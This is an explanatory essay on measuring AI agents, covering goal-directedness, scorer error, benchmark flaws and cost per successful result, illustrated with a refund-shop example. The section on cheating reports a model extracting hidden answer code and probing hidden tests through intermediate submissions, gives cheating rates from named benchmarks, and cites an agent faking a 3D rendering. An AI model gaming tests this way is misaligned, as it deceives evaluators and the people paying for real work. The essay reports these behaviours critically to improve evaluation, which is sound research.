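Another way to separate aims from ability is to keep the ability constant and change who gets the money. If an estate agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, an extra $10,000 on the price earns the agent only $150. The agent may therefore prefer a quick sale to another few weeks of viewings. When agents sell their own homes, they have the same skills but keep the whole gain.

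Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observable features. We would expect this if agents could get clients a better price but had too little reason to try.

The comparison works only if the houses are alike. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) checked this in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* using the written descriptions in property listings. Agents' own homes were more likely to have improvements, such as new paint or appliances, that ordinary data on size and location leave out. Without the descriptions, they found that agents' homes in Atlanta and Phoenix sold for 3 to 4% more. When they included about 600 words and phrases from the descriptions for each city, the difference fell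 to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta.

This correction might remove too much. If agents repaint their own homes before a sale but don't suggest it to clients, the fresh paint results from their different aims. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* reports a remaining difference of about 1.6% for licensed sellers, and about the same for their spouses, siblings and parents. The difference was larger for sellers with appraisal training and smaller where public records were more informative. Estate agents probably do use their knowledge more fully for themselves and their families than for clients, but the effect looks less than half as large as Levitt and Syverson estimated.

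### Do language models use the ability they have?

A language model has no home of its own to sell, so researchers need another way to find out what it could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, predict a model's performance from its skills and look for a shortfall. They call the result goal-directedness, meaning how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given:

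goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than it would have by choosing at random.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. Everitt and colleagues compute the score in three steps:

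1. In a separate test, the model's only job is to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors.
2. They simulate the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors from that record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that then appear tallest. The average height of these towers is the predicted result.
3. They compare the model's real towers with the prediction and with towers made from two random blocks.

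If random towers averaged 15 cm, the prediction was 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

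Another task was to decide how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, with occasional distractions and random errors in carrying out the moves. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had in a separate test of building alone, so their failures were due to inability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, yet they did no better than the others on the full task.

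These models are well out of date. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful, because a newer model can also have skills it doesn't fully use.

### Poor prompts and missing skills

A badly worded prompt might cause a shortfall. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task. But in three of the four main tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best, so wording mattered. They also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" and, separately, telling it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of the prediction.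 They did not test a wide range of prompts, so a better one might have closed more of the gap.

It is harder to rule out a skill that nobody measured. A model might measure well and stack well but do badly when a task requires both. Everitt and colleagues checked whether longer text alone made the models worse and found that it didn't explain the drop. A weakness in some other ability, such as judging how precise a measurement needs to be, still could. The estate-agent study had the same problem, since anything the data left out about the houses looked like an effect of the agents' aims. In the Italian study, which also had this problem, Lotti and colleagues put the direct saving from buying through Consip at 37% after correcting for its effect on other prices, but at 20% after also accounting for brands.

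Even a real shortfall doesn't show that a model has plans of its own. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and both habits conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any goals the model acquired in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to account for missing skills by first testing an agent's capabilities. It then changes the agent's surroundings, sometimes making the task harder and sometimes not. The agent handled changes that didn't affect the difficulty, but it did worse on harder tasks and was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. This distraction is hard to classify as either inability or a different aim, because the agent may be able to do the task without the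 cue and yet have no settled aim of its own. The researchers also used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the agent's goal before and after it reasoned. Finding that information doesn't by itself show that the agent acts on it.

A shop that can't look inside its refund agent can still investigate the agent's errors by changing one condition at a time. It could give the agent disputed claims individually, then give it the same claims in a long backlog. If the agent decides them correctly only when it gets them individually, it has the skill to judge a claim, and the shop can try a clearer prompt, smaller batches or a larger budget for each claim. If errors continue after all these changes and mostly save the shop money, different aims become the more likely explanation, because an agent that was merely confused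 should also overpay some customers.

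## How can we tell that the task was really done?

The shop has to know which of its refund agent's decisions were errors before it can find out why the agent makes them. A person or a program has to score each result, and that scorer can pass bad work or fail good work.

Both mistakes distort the success rate. Let *s* be the share of attempts that really succeeded, *f* the share of good results that the scorer fails, and *g* the share of bad results that it passes. The measured success rate is then

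*m* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*g*.

Suppose an agent handles 60 of 100 requests correctly, and the scorer fails 5% of good results and passes 30% of bad ones. It passes 57 good results and 12 bad ones, so the agent appears to succeed 69% of the time. An agent that handles only 20 requests correctly would get 43 passes, 24 of them for bad work. The scorer overrates the first agent by 9 percentage points and the second by 23.

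A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true rate with *s* = (*m* − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*). To estimate the error rates, someone has to recheck a sample of the passes and a sample of the failures.

### Five ways to score a result

| Method | In the refund case | What it misses | Which way it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program checks, for example, that no refund exceeds the price paid | Anything nobody wrote a test for | Too high, or too low if the tests accept only one solution |
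| Check of the final state | A program compares the ledger and tickets with the correct records | How the agent got there, and effects outside those records | Too high if doing nothing matches the records, too low if several outcomes are acceptable |
| Rubric graded by a model | A language model marks each reply against a list of criteria | Which faults matter most, and facts it cannot check | Often too high |
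| Blind comparison by experts | Clerks compare the agent's reply with a colleague's without knowing which is which | Whether either reply is good enough, and faults that don't show in the finished work | Either way, because experts disagree |
| Acceptance by the person who needed the work | The manager decides whether the agent's decisions can stand | Faults that appear later | Too low if the person insists on a favourite method, too high if they barely look |

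An agent can sometimes pass the final-state check by doing nothing, even though this check seems the most objective of the five. When the shop should refuse a request, the ledger should stay unchanged, so an agent that takes no action gets it right. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent can score on some published benchmarks. The shop can avoid this by also requiring a reply that gives the customer the correct reason for the refusal.

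### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Most of the evidence about what automatic tests miss comes from software. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to accept proposed code changes, so researchers can compare those decisions with the test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done this twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects that had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average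 to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

That review was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests score the solutions.

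The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, approval averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

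Some rejections were for style, but others were because the code didn't fix the issue or broke something else. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR also thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

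Newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition for which maintainers wrote the criteria. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. That figure isn't comparable with METR's because it covers only the hardest part of the benchmark, but it suggests that the problem outlasted the 2025 models.

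Relying on automatic tests also affects which tasks get into a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up much real work. METR largely agrees, describing its own tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as much "cleaner" than real work. If the refund shop tested its agent only on requests with receipts and clear dates, it would leave out the disputed cases, where it most needs to know how the agent performs.

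### Research that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research has no set of tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to judge an agent's work on questions they had already worked on themselves. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

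Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further computing for experiments, but no access to the original paper. The original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing crashed computing jobs and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened only to patch a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, the unsupported conclusions and the dense writing. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when none worked, concluded that no such method could. A scorer that checked only whether the experiments ran would have passed both attempts.

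The graders were not neutral. They knew an AI agent had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Two papers are also a small sample. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and when the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures.

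*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents open-ended tasks that METR has since added to its own tests. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, although the models were still improving on tasks that a program can check.

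Acceptance rates have risen for some other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tests agents on jobs from freelance sites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best models now produce passable work about 20% of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

### Can models or blind reviewers do the grading?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model instead. The agents in the Kirgis study used several AI reviewers while they worked, including one that saw only the finished paper and a review form. These reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The form-based reviewer never accepted a draft, but it usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. An outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and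 both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the study whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. A grader that rejects everything would look accurate on them. Newsroom America reports that in METR's later tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A shop that uses a model as a grader should therefore compare its marks with a person's on both good and bad replies.

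Experts reviewing work blind don't know whether a person or an AI system did it, which removes one source of bias, but they can still disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

With that much noise, a developer can get a bad paper accepted by submitting enough of them. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An accepted paper is weak evidence unless the developer also reveals how many it submitted.

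Reviewers who see only the finished work can be misled. IT Brew gives the example of an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The picture may look right, but a customer who needs the 3D model can't use it.

### Faults in the benchmark itself

In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarises its two complaints as badly designed tests and contamination, which means that some of the problems were in models' training data. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that the tests rejected correct solutions for at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark). Contamination makes scores too high and overly strict tests make them too low, but there is no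 reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

METR found far fewer wrongful failures. When its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for only 1 of 27 issues. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether particular failed changes were good enough. A change can be bad even when the test is too strict. With only 27 issues, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

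OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and found similar problems. It explains that developers wrote these tests to check a specific change, not to recognise every valid solution. They had often discussed the change at length beforehand, so the problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. In the refund case, a test might require payment to the customer's original card and fail an agent that correctly used a bank transfer because the customer's account was closed.

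Published scores may not cover the same tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch expects its own omissions to have a negligible effect, but omissions can matter when scores are close. An agent that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358, which would be 72% of the full 500 if it failed all the missing ones.

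### How should cheating count?

An agent can also pass by exploiting the scorer. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

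METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
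| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer by any means. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and even without cheating, its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

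The choice of rule can also change which agent looks better. For example, agent A might complete 60 of 100 tasks honestly and fail the rest, while agent B completes 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% | 50% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 71% |
| Count them as successes | 60% | 80% |

B scores higher under two of the three rules, even though it did less of the work. The shop should count cheating as failure, because it is paying for refunds that customers receive, not for what B could do.

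Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. On a different test by the security company Gray Swan, the rates were 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The figures for Opus 5.5 show that a rate from one set of tasks may not hold for another. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

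Whichever rule testers choose, they have to find the cheating first. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs before changing a score. Other researchers can repeat this kind of check if the testers publish the agents' logs, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does.

### What 18 successes out of 20 can tell us

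Even when every attempt is scored correctly, a short test leaves some uncertainty about an agent's true success rate, because the result depends partly on luck. If the refund agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its observed success rate is 90%, but an agent with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily have got the same result.

The usual textbook formula gives an interval of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 0.067, so the interval runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 100%. The formula works badly for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%.

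The Wilson interval is better. It includes every true rate *q* for which the observed 90% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *q* itself implies. The ends of the interval are the solutions of

(0.9 − *q*)² = 1.96² · *q*(1 − *q*)/20,

which are about 0.70 and 0.97. So the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. (A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.) If a rival agent succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, the difference could well be luck. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

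This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts at the same task usually aren't, because some tasks are easy for a given agent and others are too hard for it. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If the shop ran four requests five times each, it would have 20 attempts but evidence about only four requests.

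Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of attempts,

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of attempts, *k* is the number per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. With *n* = 20, *k* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 20 attempts are worth fewer than seven independent ones. The interval around 90% then runs from about 52% to 99%. Repeated attempts are useful for measuring reliability, but to estimate a success rate across all its requests, the shop will usually learn more from 20 different requests.

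Testing the agent on more tasks won't correct for a biased scorer. If the scorer passes all of the good results and half of the bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of 80% will appear to succeed 90% of the time.

### Before the shop counts the cost

The shop should first write down what counts as a finished request. A request is finished when the customer has received either the right amount or a refusal with the correct reason, and the agent has stayed within its scope.

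The shop can then try the scorer on batches where it already knows the answers. An untouched backlog should score zero. A batch that an experienced clerk has cleared should pass almost completely, and any failures give an estimate of *f*. If the shop plants mistakes in a copy of that batch, the share of those mistakes that the scorer passes is an estimate of *g*, at least for mistakes of that kind.

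For the real test, the shop should draw requests at random from the backlog, including disputed ones, and count every attempt, even those that crash or run out of budget. It should decide in advance that cheating counts as failure. A manager should recheck some passes and failures without seeing the scorer's verdict, and the shop should ask some customers whether their money arrived.

When the shop converts the success rate into a cost per success, it should convert the interval too. If each attempt costs $1, 18 successes in 20 attempts give an estimated cost per success of $1.11, with a plausible range of $1.03 to $1.43.

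## How is the cost of a successful result calculated?

The shop will pay an average of $1.11 per success only if it can retry failed requests, can tell at no cost whether a result is correct, and loses no more than the price of the attempt when the agent gets something wrong. The economist Michael Farrell's 1957 paper *The measurement of productive efficiency* set out the idea of judging a producer by what it spends on each unit of good output.

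### Farrell's two kinds of efficiency

In Farrell's terms, a producer is technically efficient if it can't cut any input without losing output. It is price efficient if its mix of inputs is the cheapest, at current prices, that can produce that output.

For an AI agent, the inputs include tokens, tool calls, computing time and any help from staff. An agent that looks up the same order five times is technically inefficient, because one lookup would let it decide the claim just as well. An agent that uses an expensive model to copy order numbers into a form is price inefficient if a cheaper model would copy them as accurately, even if it wastes no tokens.

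*Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) expresses both kinds of efficiency as ratios. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million, a clerk costs $30 an hour, and the shop's agent needs both tokens and clerk time to resolve a claim correctly.

| | Tokens | Clerk's time | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent | 100,000 | 2 minutes | $1.50 |
| Best practice with the same mix of inputs | 80,000 | 1.6 minutes | $1.20 |
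| Best practice with the cheapest mix | 120,000 | 0.6 minutes | $0.90 |

Best practice uses 80% of the agent's inputs, so the agent's technical efficiency is 0.8. Its price efficiency is 0.90 ÷ 1.20, or 0.75, because even without waste it would rely too much on the clerk. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, which Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, call cost efficiency. The shop could get the same result for 60% of what it now spends.

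Farrell took his standard from the best producers he could observe, as Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003) explain in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*. An agent with a score of 1 may therefore still waste a lot if every other known agent wastes at least as much. When somebody releases a better agent, the old one's score falls even though it works as it did before.

### Paying until an attempt succeeds

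Farrell's measures suit a producer that gets the same output each time from the same inputs, but a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) adapted the theory by treating a correct answer as the unit of output and counting how many attempts it takes to get one.

Let *C* be the average running cost of an attempt and *R* the chance that it succeeds. If *N* is the expected number of attempts, the principal always pays for the first one and, with probability 1 − *R*, ends up back where it started. So

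*N* = 1 + (1 − *R*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*R*.

The expected cost of one success is therefore *C*/*R*.

Say the shop is choosing between two agents to investigate disputed refunds. Agent A costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while Agent B costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The cost per success is $0.83 for A and $4.44 for B, so A looks clearly better on this measure.

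The formula also shows when spending more on each attempt lowers the cost per success. One common technique is to run a model three times and take the majority answer. This triples the cost, so it lowers the cost per success only if it more than triples the success rate, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds more than a third of the time. Erol and colleagues found no benefit from majority voting on any of their six sets of problems.

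### Choosing between several models and a person

The frontier cost of a problem is the lowest cost per success among the available models. Erol and colleagues also include a human expert in the comparison. They assume the expert is right nearly every time, so the expert's cost per success is the wage for the time the problem takes. A problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, takes about 12 minutes, so an answer costs $20 at the top rate for a specialist tutor, $100 an hour. If the shop's clerk earns $30 an hour and needs 16 minutes to handle a disputed refund, the clerk's cost per success is $8.

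The calculation takes the cheapest option for each problem, then averages over the problems. This order greatly affects the result. On the AIME problems, GPT-4o cost about 1 cent per attempt and was right 14.6% of the time. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives about 7 cents per success. But when Erol and colleagues took the cheaper of GPT-4o and the expert on each problem, the average was $14.01. Nearly all of that is the expert's pay, which implies that GPT-4o failed all eight of its attempts on about 70% of the problems.

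### When trying again doesn't help

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) argue in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that the reasoning behind cost per success is flawed. They point out that a model with 60% accuracy across many questions doesn't have a 60% chance of answering each one correctly, and that asking the same question again may never produce a correct answer.

Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on half of the disputed claims and 30% of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is still 60%, but the easy claims cost $0.56 per success and the hard ones $1.67, so the average is $1.11 instead of $0.83. In the extreme case, A always succeeds on 60% of claims and always fails on the others. Retrying won't resolve those, so the shop has to give them to the clerk. If the shop knew in advance which claims they were, it would pay an average of 0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $8, or $3.50.

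This objection applies mainly to a success rate pooled over many problems. Erol and colleagues avoid most of it by estimating a separate rate for each problem, but their eight attempts per problem are too few to reliably detect a small chance of success. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and the calculation will treat the problem as impossible for that model.

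Retrying can also be harder for an agent, because its mistakes can change the situation. An agent that has paid the wrong customer can't start again from the same position, as it could after a wrong answer to a maths problem.

### When nobody can recognise a correct answer

The retry argument also assumes that the principal knows when to stop retrying. If the shop can't tell a good decision from a bad one, it will accept the first decision it gets. It then pays A $0.50 per claim and gets four wrong decisions in ten.

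An unreliable checker can make an agent look cheaper. Suppose the checker passes all of A's good decisions but also 30% of its bad ones. Then 72% of A's attempts pass, and its cost per pass falls from $0.83 to $0.69, but one in six of the passed decisions is wrong. A careful checker would avoid this, but the shop would have to add the price of the check to every attempt.

The problem can be extreme on multiple-choice tests. A random guesser facing four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost per success is only four times the price of a guess, even though the guesses are worthless to anyone who doesn't already have the answers. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its cost per success was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine result.

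### When the expert is expensive, cheap or wrong

An expert who makes mistakes also costs more per success than the wage. If the shop's clerk is right 80% of the time, each correct decision costs $10 instead of $8, and again only if somebody notices the mistakes. Erol and colleagues used the top of each pay range to make near-perfect accuracy more plausible. But for GPQA Diamond, they multiplied an expert's rate of $100 an hour by about 35 minutes, which was how long skilled non-experts spent on a question. The resulting $58 per question is a rough guess, because they had no study that measured both the experts' accuracy and their pay.

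The guessed wage affects which model costs less overall, because the expert takes over whenever a model can't solve a problem. A high wage makes each failure expensive and so favours accurate models. On the AIME problems at American wages, the average cost was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and $3.41 with DeepSeek-R1, which is cheaper to run. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, the average cost was $1.29 with o1 and $0.84 with R1.

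### Putting a price on errors, delay and abstention

The remedy that Zellinger and Thomson propose is to drop the retries and ask what a single attempt costs the principal, including the consequences. They add three prices to the running cost:

- the price of error, which is the most the principal would pay to avoid one wrong result;
- the price of latency, which is what it would pay to get the result a unit of time sooner;
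- the price of abstention, which is what it would pay to avoid getting no answer, for example when the system passes a question to a person.

The principal always pays the running cost *C* and waits for *t* minutes. With probability *e* it also suffers an error, and with probability *a* it gets no answer. If the three prices are *P* per error, *D* per minute and *H* per abstention, the expected cost of a request is

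*C* + *Pe* + *Dt* + *Ha*.

The best agent is the one with the lowest total. If agents A and B answer every claim and delay costs nothing, A's total is 0.50 + 0.4*P* and B's is 4 + 0.1*P*. These are equal when 0.3*P* = 3.50, so B is better when *P*, the cost of an undetected error, is more than about $11.67.

| Price of error | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.90 | $4.10 |
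| $11.67 | $5.17 | $5.17 |
| $50 | $20.50 | $9.00 |

A came out far ahead on cost per success because that measure rests on the assumption that the shop could correct every error by running A again. Zellinger and Thomson observe that, when only cost and accuracy are considered, cost per success resembles their own measure with one fixed price of error. For any given set of agents, that price is the lowest cost per success in the set. Call it *v*. An agent's total at that price is *C* + *v*(1 − *R*), which equals *v* + (*C* − *vR*). No agent has a *C*/*R* below *v*, so *C* − *vR* is zero for an agent whose cost per success is *v* and positive for every other agent. In this example, choosing by cost per success therefore means treating each error as a loss of $0.83.

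The other two prices can also change the choice. If A takes one minute, B takes five, and the shop values a minute at $0.50, B's extra delay costs $2 and raises the break-even price of error to $18.33.

Abstention can lower the expected cost of using an agent that can tell which claims it is likely to get wrong. Of every 100 claims, A would get 40 wrong. Suppose it hands 30 to the clerk at $8 each, including 25 of those 40. Its expected cost per claim becomes 0.50 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.15*P*. When the price of an error, *P*, is $15, this comes to $5.15, compared with $6.50 if A answers every claim and $5.50 for B.

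### Reasoning models on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson used their measure to examine when a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, is worth its price. They tested three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama) on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

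If delay is ignored, the reasoning models were the better choice on average even at a very low price of error. The threshold price is $0.01 in the paper's abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in its results section and chart. Even $0.20 is low compared with wages, since an error that makes someone spend five minutes redoing the work costs more than that if the person earns over $2.40 an hour.

Accounting for delay considerably raises the error cost above which reasoning models are the better choice. They were generally better when an error cost more than $10 and a minute's delay cost no more than $5. For delay at $10 a minute, the paper's results section gives a threshold of $100, but its introduction gives $10.

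The exact thresholds are weak evidence about current models. Prices have changed since the test in June 2025, and Zellinger and Thomson drew their questions from the public training portion of MATH, so the models may have seen some of them before. Maths questions also have definite answers, whereas for a disputed refund the shop would first have to decide what counts as an error.

### What does a wrong diagnosis cost?

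The measure is only as good as the prices a principal puts into it. To show how to estimate one, Zellinger and Thomson work out the price of a diagnostic error from American malpractice claims. They multiply the average cost of a lawsuit by the chance that an error leads to one:

price of error = cost of a lawsuit × P(lawsuit | error).

Nobody observes that chance directly, so they use Bayes' theorem to obtain it from three other figures:

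P(lawsuit | error) = P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) ÷ P(error).

The calculation uses two-thirds as the share of lawsuits that involve a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years and makes an estimated 100,000 diagnoses in that time. The calculation also assumes that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then ⅔ × 0.00001 ÷ 0.01, or one in 1,500. With an average payout of about $500,000, the price of error is $333 per wrong diagnosis.

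Yet they introduce the calculation with a price of about $1,000, and later give a range of $100 to $1,000. The inputs are uncertain enough to produce a range at least that wide. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong instead of one in 100, the same formula would give $67, because the same number of lawsuits would be spread over five times as many errors.

A larger problem is that the formula counts only the cost of lawsuits. On these figures, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors never lead to a claim, so the formula assigns them no cost, however much they harm the patient. A refund shop that counted only its own losses would likewise assign no cost to errors affecting customers who quietly give up.

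A principal may not need an exact price for a mistake, though. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the same across much of that range. If agents A and B were diagnosing patients, B would be the better choice whether a mistake cost $67, $333 or $1,000. The shop only has to judge whether a wrong refund decision costs it more or less than $11.67.

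### The cost-accuracy frontier

Testers often plot agents' cost against their success rate. The cost-accuracy frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both measures. A and B are on the frontier because A costs less than B but succeeds less often. An agent that costs $5 and succeeds 85% of the time is off it, because B costs less and succeeds more often.

A principal can use the frontier to discard poor options, but not to choose between those that remain. Moving from A to B costs $3.50 more per claim and prevents 0.3 errors, or $11.67 per error prevented. This is the slope between the two points on the chart. Whether it is a good price depends on how much an error costs the principal, which the chart doesn't show.

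Some agents on the frontier are never the best choice, whatever an error costs. Suppose a third agent costs $3 and succeeds 70% of the time. Neither A nor B beats it on both cost and success rate, so it is on the frontier. But it is better than A only if an error costs more than $25, and better than B only if an error costs less than $5. The shop could do better by sending a random 71% of claims to B and the rest to A, which would also cost about $3 per claim but succeed 81% of the time.

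### Cheap agents below the minimum standard

Dividing cost by success rate ranks all the agents, but it can rank a useless one first. An agent that costs 1 cent and succeeds 5% of the time has a cost per success of $0.20, less than a quarter of A's. If the shop used it to answer customers, it would send 19 wrong decisions for every correct one. The ratio counts each wrong decision as a loss of only 1 cent. If the price of error is above about $0.89, A is the better choice.

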